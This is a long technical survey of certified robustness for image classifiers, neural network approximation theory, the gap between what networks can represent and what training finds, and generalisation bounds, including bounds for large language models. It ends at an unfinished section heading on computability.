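The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is 88.6% accurate on its own. Smoothing lowers its clean accuracy to 82.8% with σ = 0.25, 77.1% with σ = 0.5 and 60.0% with σ = 1. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trace part of this loss to the denoiser. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise, so stronger noise can produce images unlike the classifier's training data. They retrained the classifier on noise chosen to make it misclassify images, and report higher certified accuracy on ImageNet.

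The best noise level σ differs between images, so Sun and colleagues let a second smoothed classifier choose it. They proved that the certificate remains valid if the choice is the same throughout the ball around the image. The final radius is therefore the smaller of the radii within which σ and the predicted class are each guaranteed not to change.

The benefit on ImageNet is doubtful. In the paper's tests, an unmodified diffusion classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the first three radii, beating the new method each time. At radius 2, which σ = 0.5 cannot reach with 10,000 votes, the classifier with σ fixed at 1 certified 24.0%, compared with 17.0% for the new method. The new method provides one classifier with moderate results at every radius.

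### The cost of the votes

Certifying one photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that 50,000 photographs would take more than 1,500 hours at that speed on one graphics processor. A prediction without a radius takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 votes, but the vote was too close to call on 12% of the photographs, compared with 1% with 10,000 votes. An attacker can also make the system abstain by pushing the vote towards a tie without leaving the certified radius.

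Denoising can make certification far slower. *DensePure* (2022) uses several denoising steps and repeats the whole process for a further majority vote, which took 52 minutes per photograph in one test by Lei and colleagues. The smaller of their own networks takes 53 seconds for 100,000 votes and 6 seconds for 10,000, and the extra votes add at most one percentage point to certified accuracy.

Certificates usually don't use all the information in the votes. Suppose A gets 60% and no other class gets more than 5%. With σ = 0.5, setting p_B to 1 − p_A = 0.4 gives a radius of 0.13, while setting it to 0.05 gives 0.47. But bounding all 1,000 ImageNet classes separately requires dividing the allowed failure probability among them, which loosens each bound. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces the effective number of classes to between three and five without running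 the network again.

Other methods replace the votes. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares in a single pass, then subtract a safety margin set on held-out images. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of that from sampling, and the computation saved makes up for the training after about 100,000 images. The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the held-out images, which excludes images an attacker has already altered.

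*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) does cover altered images, but again only on average. Its quick test approves or rejects each prediction, and at most 5% of inputs may be both approved and successfully attacked. The test needs one run of the network, plus 50 to choose the class. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, it approved 56.11% of predictions, whereas ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs certified 70.06%. Because the 5% is a share of all inputs, up to about 9% of the approved predictions could be successfully attacked.

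*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) approximates the network by a linear function near the image and samples from the resulting distribution. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices. A confidence interval for these samples accounts only for random variation, so the approximation error needs its own bound. Linear extrapolation predicted the wrong class for the earlier network with two inputs.

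### Small changes to every pixel

Smoothing is much weaker against ℓ∞ attacks. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 colour values, so changing each by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length √150,528 × ε, or 388ε. The radius of 1.16 therefore guarantees robustness only up to ε = 0.0030, or about 0.76/255, which is less than one brightness level.

The ImageNet test on RobustBench allows each pixel value to change by up to 4/255, which corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying this radius requires noise with a σ of at least 1.6, and σ = 1 already reduced clean accuracy by almost 29 points in Carlini and colleagues' experiments.

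A better analysis of the same votes cannot overcome this limit, because Cohen and colleagues proved that for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares on the original input but a different majority on the perturbed one. Changing every colour value by 0.77/255 is such a perturbation. A stronger ℓ∞ certificate would have to use more information about the network or a different kind of noise.

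Higher resolution need not weaken the guarantee per colour value. Averaging blocks of 4 × 4 pixels turns a 224 × 224 photograph into a 56 × 56 one and cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter, so a classifier can tolerate four times the σ on the larger photograph. The ℓ2 radius then grows fourfold, as does the square root of the number of colour values, so the guarantee per value stays the same.

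### How a certificate can be false

With a failure probability of 0.001 per image, certifying 50,000 images could produce about 50 false certificates. Lowering the failure probability to 2 × 10⁻⁸ per image reduces the chance of even one false certificate among all 50,000 to at most 0.001, and it lowers the cap for 100,000 votes only from 3.81σ to 3.57σ.

A more serious error can arise in systems that discard some noisy copies, such as those on which the base classifier is unsure, and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (September 2026) showed in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that putting these vote shares into the usual formula can give a radius that is too large. If a system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest vote for A, only 9% of all copies were both kept and assigned to A. The half-space argument applies to the 9% but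 not to the 90%, because the share of copies kept can change as the input moves.

In their one-dimensional example, σ is 1, and the system keeps only noisy copies below −1 or above 1 and labels them by sign. For the input −0.1, the negative class gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the winning class changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives shares of 18.4% for the negative class and 13.6% for the positive class, and a radius of exactly 0.1.

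This correction is always valid and needs no extra runs of the network. The usual formula remains valid if the kept copies form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For some other sets, Khilji and colleagues derive larger radii from a bound on how widely the kept copies spread.

On a published CIFAR-10 classifier with such a filter, the faulty calculation gave 60.07% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. The corrected figure was 32.02%, lower than the 39.17% for the same classifier without a filter. Khilji and colleagues also attacked 128 images and confirmed that the label changed inside the faulty radius for twelve of them.

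Rounding is a further risk, because the theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise and computers can only approximate it. Khilji and colleagues checked their conversion of vote counts into radii on 2,000 images, using arithmetic that rounds outwards so that the true value stays within the computed limits. They point out that this check does not cover generating the noise or running the network.

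## What approximation theory promises and what training delivers

A bound on a network's error at every input would be far stronger than a certificate, which covers only a small ball around one input. If every class score is within ε of its true value at every input, and the true scores always have a margin above 2ε, then the network classifies every input correctly, even under attack or after a distribution shift. Approximation theory proves that such networks exist and gives the number of parameters they need. In Hartmann and Richter's breakdown of the error, these results address only the approximation error. Training still has to find the network from a finite number of examples, and achieving a small error at every input can require more examples than anyone could collect.

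### Building functions out of bumps

By the universal approximation theorem, for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region of d-dimensional space, and every ε > 0, there is a network Φ with one hidden layer such that

|f(x) − Φ(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the region

Kutyniok credits the theorem to George Cybenko, whose 1989 proof covers S-shaped activation functions. The theorem also holds for ReLU and every other continuous, non-polynomial activation function. Polynomials fail because a hidden layer whose activation function is a polynomial of degree k can only produce polynomials of degree at most k. The theorem sets no limit on how many hidden units a network may need.

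In one dimension, three ReLU units are enough to build a bump. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, uses

g(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − ½) + 2·relu(x − 1)

This function rises from 0 with slope 2 and reaches 1 at x = ½, where the second unit switches on and changes the slope to −2. It returns to 0 at x = 1, where the third unit switches on and keeps it at 0. To approximate f, we place narrow, overlapping copies of this bump at evenly spaced points and scale each one to the value of f at its peak. Their sum connects those values with straight lines. If the slope of f stays between −1 and 1, points 0.2 apart give an error of at most 0.1, and points 0.02 apart give an error of at most 0.01.

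In higher dimensions, the points form a grid. With a spacing of 0.2, the interval from 0 to 1 has six grid points, but a ten-dimensional cube has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

### How many parameters a given accuracy takes

Smooth functions need fewer parameters. Yarotsky considered functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose derivatives up to order s are all at most 1 in size. He proved that a single ReLU architecture, with suitable weights, can approximate any of them to within ε at every point. The number of weights is at most

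c · ε^(−d/s) · (ln(1/ε) + 1)

where c depends on d and s. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the power ε^(−d/s) is ten billion if s = 1, but only 10 if s = 10. Ten is not a realistic number of weights, because c can be huge. The proof pieces together Taylor polynomials, and a single polynomial of degree 9 in ten variables can have 92,378 coefficients. The power is more informative about the cost of extra accuracy. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by another ten billion if s = 1, and by 10 if s = 10.

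Networks can imitate polynomials cheaply because depth makes multiplication cheap. Applying g to its own output doubles the number of teeth, so m layers produce a sawtooth with 2^(m−1) teeth. Let gₖ be the result of applying g k times. Then

x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4ᵐ

approximates x² between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 4^(−m−1). Ten layers of three units each bring the error down to 0.00000024, if connections may skip layers. A network with one hidden layer would need more than 700 units for the same accuracy, because each unit adds only one corner. Squares then give products, since xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), and products give polynomials.

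Yarotsky also showed that the power ε^(−d/s) is unavoidable if the weights have to vary continuously with the target function. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov--Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) describes his later theorem, which improves on this rate using extremely deep networks. For functions of bounded slope, W weights give an error of order W^(−2/d), which reduces the ten billion weights in the example to 100,000. The earlier lower bound implies that the weights of these networks must jump as the target changes, so two nearly identical targets can get very different weights.

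In 1993 Andrew Barron proved that some functions escape the curse of dimensionality altogether. The Fourier transform splits a function into waves of different frequencies ω with amplitudes f̂(ω). Barron's condition is that

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

is finite, which means that high frequencies contribute little. A network with one hidden layer of n S-shaped units can then achieve a root-mean-square error of at most 2rC/√n on a ball of radius r, in any dimension. The proof writes f as an average over infinitely many units and draws n of them at random. As in an opinion poll, the typical error shrinks like 1/√n, and at least one draw must do as well as the typical one. A pair of ReLU units can replace each S-shaped unit.

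For the bell curve exp(−|x|²/2), C is at most √d, so 400d units are enough for an error of 0.1 on a ball of radius 1. In ten dimensions that is 4,000 units. The dimension no longer affects the rate, but it still affects the condition on C. For other functions C can grow exponentially with d, and a standard way to ensure that it is finite is to assume somewhat more than d/2 derivatives. Barron's theorem also bounds only an average error, whereas Yarotsky's bounds the error at every point.

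### Counting bits

Bölcskei, Grohs and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks*, derived a limit for all networks by treating a network as a compressed description of a function. Suppose every function in some class lies within ε of at least one function on a list. The metric entropy of the class is the base-2 logarithm of the length of the shortest such list, which is the number of bits needed to identify one function on it.

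If a function on the interval from 0 to 1 starts at 0 and has a slope between −1 and 1, it can be approximated to within ε by a zigzag line that goes up or down with slope 1 or −1 on each step of length ε. One bit per step records the direction, so ten bits are enough to describe any such function to within 0.1. For functions with s derivatives in d dimensions, the number of bits grows like ε^(−d/s), the same power as in Yarotsky's theorem.

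To store a network with M nonzero weights, one records which units are connected and rounds each weight to a number of digits proportional to log(1/ε). Bölcskei and colleagues showed that this takes at most a constant times M · log M · log(1/ε) bits. If such networks approximate every function in a class to within ε, the bits describe each function to that accuracy, so their number must be at least the metric entropy of the class. Apart from logarithmic factors, M must therefore be at least the metric entropy, whatever algorithm is used to choose the weights.

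They also proved that networks reach this limit for every class that wavelets, shearlets or similar systems describe optimally. These systems build images out of localised waves. One of the classes consists of images with smooth regions separated by smooth curves, a crude model of a photograph. Elbrächter, Perekrestenko and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory*, extended the theory to ReLU networks and to systems used for sound-like signals. So a network can match the best specialised method on very different kinds of functions.

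The limit depends on rounding the weights. Bölcskei and colleagues cite a theorem that, with one specially constructed activation function, 9d + 3 hidden units can approximate any continuous function on the d-dimensional unit cube to any accuracy. In ten dimensions, that is 93 units. All the information about the function must then be stored in the weights, which grow faster than any fixed power of 1/ε as the allowed error ε shrinks.

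### A bump between the samples

Elbrächter and colleagues put no constraint on the learning algorithm or the amount of training data. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) studied how far these rates can still be achieved when a learner knows only the function's values at m points. They considered functions that networks approximate extremely well, meaning that for every n, some network with n weights comes within n^(−α) of the function at every point.

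Suppose α = 10, the inputs have ten dimensions, and the networks have at most four layers and weights no larger than 1. Making the error ten times smaller then takes only 1.26 times as many weights, but guaranteeing this improvement takes about a trillion times as many samples, even with the best possible method. For any α, the number of samples needed to guarantee error ε with d-dimensional inputs grows at least like ε^(−d). If the depth has no limit, the guaranteed error does not shrink like any power of the number of samples. Polynomials in one variable have no such gap, since the values at m distinct points determine any polynomial of degree below m.

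Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, gave a short proof that places a bump where there are no samples. They center a cube on each of the m sample points, extending ¼·m^(−1/d) in every direction. Together these cubes fill at most 2^(−d) of the unit cube. With a million samples in ten dimensions, each cube extends 0.063 from its sample and all of them together fill less than a thousandth of the space, so a random point almost certainly has no sample within 0.063 of it in the ℓ∞ norm.

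A small network can put a bump at that point. Thirty ReLU units compute ten one-dimensional bumps of height 1, one for each coordinate, and one more unit adds them up, subtracts 9 and applies the ReLU. The result is 1 at the centre and 0 outside the empty cube. The training values are all zero, as they would be if the bump pointed downwards or did not exist. Whatever function the learner returns must therefore be wrong by at least 1 at the centre for either the upward or the downward bump.

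The bump hardly affects the average error, because the empty cube takes up only a billionth of the space. A learner that returns zero everywhere has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.00003, and if it is tested on a million random inputs, the chance that one of them lands in the cube is only about one in 1,000. In the example with α = 10, the bounds of Grohs and Voigtlaender and the sharper bound of Grohs and colleagues together imply that making the root-mean-square error ten times smaller takes about 50 to 160 times as many samples, instead of a trillion times as many.

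These are rates, which may only show up at extreme accuracies. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, proved a bound with explicit constants. The target is itself a ReLU network, with d inputs, L layers, at most 3d units per layer and weights of at most c. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1/1024 everywhere takes at least

2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

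samples. For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, that is about 10¹⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, although the target has only about 11,000 parameters. The bound holds even if the learner chooses each sample point after seeing the earlier answers.

The number is so large because weights of up to 2 in layers of 45 units allow very steep bumps. If instead the squared weights in each layer add up to at most 4, and so do the squared biases, the same theorem requires about 7 × 10¹⁵ samples for an error of 1/1024, but only five for an error of 0.01. Berner and colleagues proved an upper bound of about 10⁷⁰ samples for an error of 0.01, and they suspect that both bounds can be improved. The theorem therefore does not show that learning is intractable when the weights are well controlled and moderate accuracy is enough.

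### Why the worst case matters

An attacker looks for the bump, and a shift in the data can move many inputs into it. A bound on the error at every point holds in both cases, which is why Berner and colleagues consider it necessary for security-critical uses such as face recognition.

A safe image classifier, however, mainly needs to be right on plausible pictures and images close to them, not on the whole unit cube, which consists almost entirely of noise that no camera would record. The theorems also assume nothing about the target except that networks can represent or approximate it. Adversarial training adds the assumption that the right label is constant near each training image, which rules out a bump there. We cannot tell from these bounds how much such assumptions reduce the number of samples needed.

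They are also worst-case results in another sense, because they show only that every learning method fails on some target. The targets that occur in practice may be much easier, and experiments are needed to find out whether they are.

### What trained networks reach

In *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, Adcock and Dexter (2020) trained fully connected ReLU networks on known functions, mostly with at most about 1,000 samples. They compared the networks with compressed sensing, which fits a sum of about 3,000 polynomials to the samples and favours solutions in which only a few coefficients are large. All errors are root-mean-square, relative to the size of the function.

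One target was the very smooth function exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64), with eight inputs between −1 and 1. Compressed sensing got nearly eight digits right, while the networks got no more than three. The function varies only between 0.88 and 0.93, so an error of 0.001 is about 2% of its range. Theory guarantees that networks can match compressed sensing here, so the shortfall must come from training.

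The networks did better on rougher functions. On another function of eight inputs, compressed sensing had an error of about 0.02, and the best networks about a fifth of that. On a function that jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary, compressed sensing failed to converge in two or more dimensions, while the networks were accurate to up to two digits.

Two ReLU units can approximate such a jump with a steep ramp, but an error of 0.001 requires a weight of about a million. Adcock and Dexter started with small weights, because training often failed with larger ones, and reduced the step size as training went on. The weights never grew large enough to reach the highly accurate network that exists according to approximation theory, which is far from where training starts.

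Adcock and Dexter also proved that a network with a suitable architecture and loss function would match compressed sensing on very smooth functions, using the same number of samples. But the network does this by imitating polynomials, so like them it would approximate functions with jumps poorly. Bölcskei and colleagues found in experiments that ordinary gradient descent came close to the optimal trade-off between error and number of weights. The gap between theory and training therefore depends on the target function and the accuracy required, though neither group tested every architecture or training method.

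Adcock and Dexter measured average errors, so most of their results understate the worst case, but they noticed narrow spikes in some networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly. Berner and colleagues measured the largest error directly in 8,640 training runs, in which networks with one or three inputs learned to copy randomly generated networks. The largest error was consistently well above the average, often because the target had a spike that the samples missed. In a separate example with 1,000 samples of a smooth function of one variable, the largest error was 0.19, which was 68 times the average of 0.0028.

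### Recurrent networks and transformers

The classical theorems require a new and usually larger network for each improvement in accuracy. *Recurrent neural networks approximate continuous functions* (Abadie, Hutter and Bölcskei, 2026) proves that a single recurrent network, which feeds its hidden state back into itself at every step, can reach any desired accuracy by running for more steps. For every continuous function on the interval from −1 to 1, there is a ReLU recurrent network with at most 5,320 hidden units whose output approaches the function everywhere on the interval as the network runs. For a cubic polynomial, the guaranteed bound on the error halves every 288 steps after an initial period.

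Such a network has about 28 million weights. In general, they need unlimited precision, which no digital computer provides. This follows from metric entropy. If each weight had a fixed number of digits, the network could hold only a fixed number of bits, too few to describe every continuous function to any desired accuracy. The theorem also covers only functions of one variable and does not address training.

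Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, avoid the problem of infinite precision by working with the rounded numbers that digital computers use. They convert any circuit, meaning a fixed sequence of elementary operations, into a ReLU network that reproduces it exactly, including overflow errors. Each operation becomes a small block of units, so the network grows with the circuit. They cite methods for turning ReLU networks into transformers, which would extend the result to them.

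They conclude that "no reasoning task lies beyond the reach of neural networks". This is true only in the sense of universal approximation, since they assume perfect data and idealised training. Someone who already has a circuit for a task can convert it into a network without training, but nobody has a circuit for recognising a tumour.

More expressive architectures do not make learning from samples easier in the worst case. The lower bound of Berner and colleagues applies to every class of functions that contains their ReLU networks, including any class of transformers large enough to reproduce them. Grohs and colleagues showed that the gap also exists for neural operators, which take a whole function as input, such as the initial temperature at every point of a metal plate. If the error has to be small for every input function in a compact set, the best guaranteed error shrinks more slowly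 than any negative power of the number of samples.

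## Information-theoretic bounds on error with new data

A network needs far fewer training examples to achieve a small average error than a small error at every input, and fewer than classical statistics would suggest. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how hard this is to explain. They trained a small version of the image network Inception, with about 1.65 million parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Without the usual measures against overfitting, it classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again, it still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, no better than guessing.

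The generalisation gap, the difference between the error on new data and the error on the training data, is therefore about 14 percentage points with real labels and 90 with random ones. Both networks had the same architecture and training method, so a bound that depends only on these has to allow for a gap of about 90 points. This makes it useless for the network trained on real labels.

### Why counting parameters fails

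Classical theory measures the flexibility of a class of functions by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If this is much smaller than the number of training examples, with high probability every function in the class has a training error close to its true error, a property called uniform convergence. But Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 parameters, a sixteenth as many as their Inception network has.

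Training did reach functions that fit the random labels, which counts against the idea that it only ever reaches a small, simple part of what the architecture can represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) adds an argument about noise. If 10% of labels are unpredictable, even the best classifier errs on 10% of new data. A network that fits its training set perfectly then has a gap of at least 10 points between its training error and its error on new data, however large the training set is, so no valid bound on that gap can shrink to zero.

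### Information in the weights

A better bound has to depend on what the network took from its data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended a result of Russo and Zou to obtain one. Let S be a training set of n independent examples, W the weights that training produces, and I the mutual information between them, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, the expected generalisation gap is at most

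√(I / 2n)

For n = 50,000 images and I = 1,000 nats, the bound is √(1,000/100,000) = 0.1. A bound this small allows the weights to carry an average of only 0.02 nats of information per image.

If the weights were independent of the training set, the training images would measure error as well as fresh test images do, and the expected gap would be zero. Mutual information measures how far the weights are from independence, and the proof uses it to bound the expected gap. When training consists of choosing the best of 1,000 fixed classifiers, for example, the mutual information is at most ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, so the expected gap is at most 0.8 percentage points.

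The bound also holds correctly for random labels. Weights that fit 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain all the information in those labels, which is 50,000 × ln 10, or about 115,000 nats. The bound is then 1.07, which is vacuous because no classifier's gap can exceed 1. For the bound to match the 14-point gap with real labels, the mutual information I would have to be about 2,000 nats.

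Nobody knows whether the mutual information I between a deep network's weights and its training set is small. Computing I requires knowing how the weights, in a space of a million dimensions, are distributed across all possible training sets, and the data distribution is unknown. I can also be infinite even when no single example matters much. For instance, the average of 50,000 measurements, computed to unlimited precision, carries infinite information about them in its digits, although it barely depends on any one of them. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) avoids this problem by using the information between the weights and each training example separately. If the measurements are normally distributed, this bounds the gap between training error and error on new data at 0.002 for any loss between 0 and 1. For a deep network, the separate terms are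 still very hard to estimate.

### Bounds that can be computed

PAC-Bayes bounds replace I with a quantity that can be calculated from one training run. Before seeing the data, one fixes a probability distribution P over weights, called the prior. After training, one chooses another distribution Q, usually a cloud around the trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every Q satisfies

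error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)))

where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) explains the link to the previous theorem: with the best possible prior, the average of this divergence over training sets is exactly I. Any other prior gives a larger average, but a valid bound.

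In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) applied this to networks that distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, trained on 55,000 MNIST images. They centred P on the random starting weights and then adjusted Q to minimise the bound. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144 nats and the training error of Q was 2.8%. The formula above bounds the error at 24.5%, and the sharper version they used bounds it at 16.1%. Across six networks, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while test error was about 3%. With random labels, the bound was correctly vacuous.

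These bounds apply to a network that draws new weights from Q for each prediction, not to the original trained network. They are also a far worse measure of error than an ordinary test score. They are useful for explaining the result, because they prove from the training data alone that such a network must generalise to some extent.

Compression gives a simpler bound of the same kind. Suppose a trained network can be stored in a file of C bits, in a format fixed before anyone saw the data. There are at most 2^C such files, so few that it is unlikely for any of them to fit a large sample by luck. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most

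√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Counting bits in this way (metric entropy) earlier gave a minimum size for networks that approximate a function well, but here it gives tighter bounds for smaller ones. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 50,000 images, the file must be no longer than about 180 bytes.

### Language models

Language models have far more training data relative to their size. The first compression bounds for them counted each document as one example and required such extreme compression that the models wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) instead counts tokens, the words or word fragments that a model predicts one at a time. Tokens in a text are not independent, so the paper uses a theorem that allows each item in a sequence to depend on the earlier ones.

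A bound computed from 1.2 trillion tokens, with weights rounded to about two bits each, guarantees that LLaMA2-7B has an expected loss of at most 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The bound for the 70-billion-parameter version is weaker, at 6.39 bits. The larger model fits the text better, but this is outweighed by its larger file, since the number of tokens is the same. The guarantee covers new continuations of the contexts in the sample, but not new contexts.

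*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between training loss and expected loss for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The bound's main term is proportional to c, the model's file size in nats per training token, while the earlier bound's was proportional to √c. This is a large improvement, because c is only about 0.1 at three bits per parameter. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the gap is at most 1.8, while guessing would give a loss of 11. The bound shrinks as models grow, because larger models lose less accuracy from rounding and their losses vary less from token to token. Like the bound of Lotfi and colleagues, it covers only contexts that appear in the training data.

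Newer methods do not always give tighter bounds. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features a model uses, rather than its parameters. It bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small at 14.84 bits, barely below the 15.62 bits for random guessing. Lotfi and colleagues had already obtained a bound of 7.61 bits for a GPT-2 model of the same size, though on different data.

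The most practical result concerns fine-tuning. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on problems whose answers a program can check. Only the change to the weights counts towards the file size, because the original model was fixed beforehand. They first trained a "teacher" with no limit on its file size, then trained a "student" to imitate it with a tiny, coarsely rounded update. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. With the 456,285 mathematics questions, a penalty of 8 points allows an update of about one kilobyte.

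The theorem requires that the original model did not depend on the training questions. Many of these questions come from public collections, so some may have been in Qwen's training data, which would weaken the guarantee. A plain test on 4,096 fresh questions would estimate the true accuracy to within about two percentage points, without compression.

### Can uniform convergence explain generalisation?

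Other researchers tried to use the size of the weights to bound the gap for the original network, without compressing or randomising it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested such bounds on MNIST in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. As the number of training images m grew, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68 because the weights moved further from their starting values. The bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch of images.

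They then proved that in some cases no bound based on two-sided uniform convergence can work. A linear classifier illustrates the argument. Its weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. Every input consists of a weak signal that agrees with the label, plus random noise in a huge number of dimensions. If the signal and noise are suitably sized, the signal moves a new input's score by 4 in the right direction and the noise moves it by about 1 either way, so the classifier mislabels fewer than one new input in 10,000. The weights also include the noise from each training input, which moves that input's own score another 32 in the right direction.

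Reversing the noise in every training input changes the scores to 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every input wrong. The reversed data set was just as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound must hold on a typical data set for every classifier that training could have produced from another typical data set. This classifier is one of them, and its error is 100% on the reversed data set but almost zero on new data, so the bound on the difference must be close to 1. Excluding all functions that training would never produce doesn't help, because training does produce this classifier.

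In this example the classifier's error is higher on the sample than on new data, whereas a guarantee only has to rule out the reverse. Nagarajan and Kolter answer that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated in one direction only, also become nearly vacuous in their examples. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy gave a stronger reply to them in 2020 by applying uniform convergence to a simpler substitute for the trained classifier and separately bounding the difference between the two. In the linear example, a natural substitute keeps the signal in the weights and drops the noise. Nagarajan and Kolter also concede that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit penalties on their weights. Their theorem therefore rules out one direct way of deriving a bound in particular examples, and the non-vacuous bounds above use a different method that changes the network first.

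Many researchers now explain generalisation by saying that training tends to select simple functions among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function with low error on new data. The compression bound holds because there are few short files, whatever they contain, so it does not provide this connection. A format chosen in advance could give its shortest files to very complicated functions, and the bound would still hold.

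### The information bottleneck

A more ambitious theory concerns the information that a network's layers carry about its inputs. The information bottleneck, a method related to rate-distortion theory, summarises the input by keeping what matters for the label and discarding the rest. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that small networks learn such summaries during training. The layers first gained information about both input and label, then slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, and they attributed the networks' good generalisation to the compression.

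Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed each step in 2018. Compression appeared in networks with the S-shaped tanh function but generally not in those with ReLU, although the ReLU networks generalised too. It also appeared when they removed the randomness from gradient descent. They concluded that compression appeared because tanh flattens out at large inputs and the measurement sorts each unit's outputs into bins.

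This can happen even with a single unit. Suppose the input takes the eight values ±0.25, ±0.5, ±0.75 and ±1 equally often, so it carries 3 bits of information, and the bins are 0.1 wide. With a weight of 1, the tanh outputs fall into eight different bins, and the measured information is 3 bits. With a weight of 10, all outputs are close to −1 or 1, so they occupy only two bins and the measured information is 1 bit. But the eight outputs still differ, so the true information remains 3 bits. A ReLU unit gives 2 bits with either weight.

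Defenders of the theory replied that better measurements do find compression in ReLU networks. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell reported in 2019 that compression occurs even when the activation function does not flatten out, but that it varies a great deal between training runs. They also found that only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. In the same year, Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned measurements track how tightly a layer clusters inputs of the same class, which is a real effect but not strictly a loss of information. In 2023, Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound that connects compression with the generalisation gap, but the bound also depends on how much information the weights carry about the training set. Compressing the inputs can help, but the original claim that compression explains why deep networks generalise has not held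 up.

### Inputs that an average leaves out

These bounds all limit the average loss over data like the training data, so rare inputs hardly affect them. A bound of 16% on the error for handwritten digits would still hold if the network misread every 4 with a closed top. The bound doesn't give the probability that the network's answer for a particular image is right.

These bounds also don't cover adversarial attacks, since a network with a small generalisation gap can still have a robust accuracy of zero. Xu and Raginsky's theorem does apply to the worst loss within a perturbation radius, because that loss also lies between 0 and 1. But adversarially trained networks have had a gap of about 50 percentage points in this loss on CIFAR-10. If that is typical, their weights must contain at least 25,000 nats of information about the training set, and no bound of this form can guarantee a small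 gap for them.

The bounds no longer apply when the data change after training. Zhu and colleagues can restore a guarantee for new kinds of problems only with labelled examples of those problems, and the guarantee then amounts to an ordinary test score with a margin of error.

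## When no algorithm can find the network that exists

Training can fail to find a good network because it has too few examples or too little computing time. For some problems, more of either would not help, because a digital computer has to approximate real numbers such as π. Computability theory studies which problems a machine can still solve under this restriction, given unlimited time and memory. Its standard model of a digital computer is the Turing machine.

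### A threshold that no machine can compute

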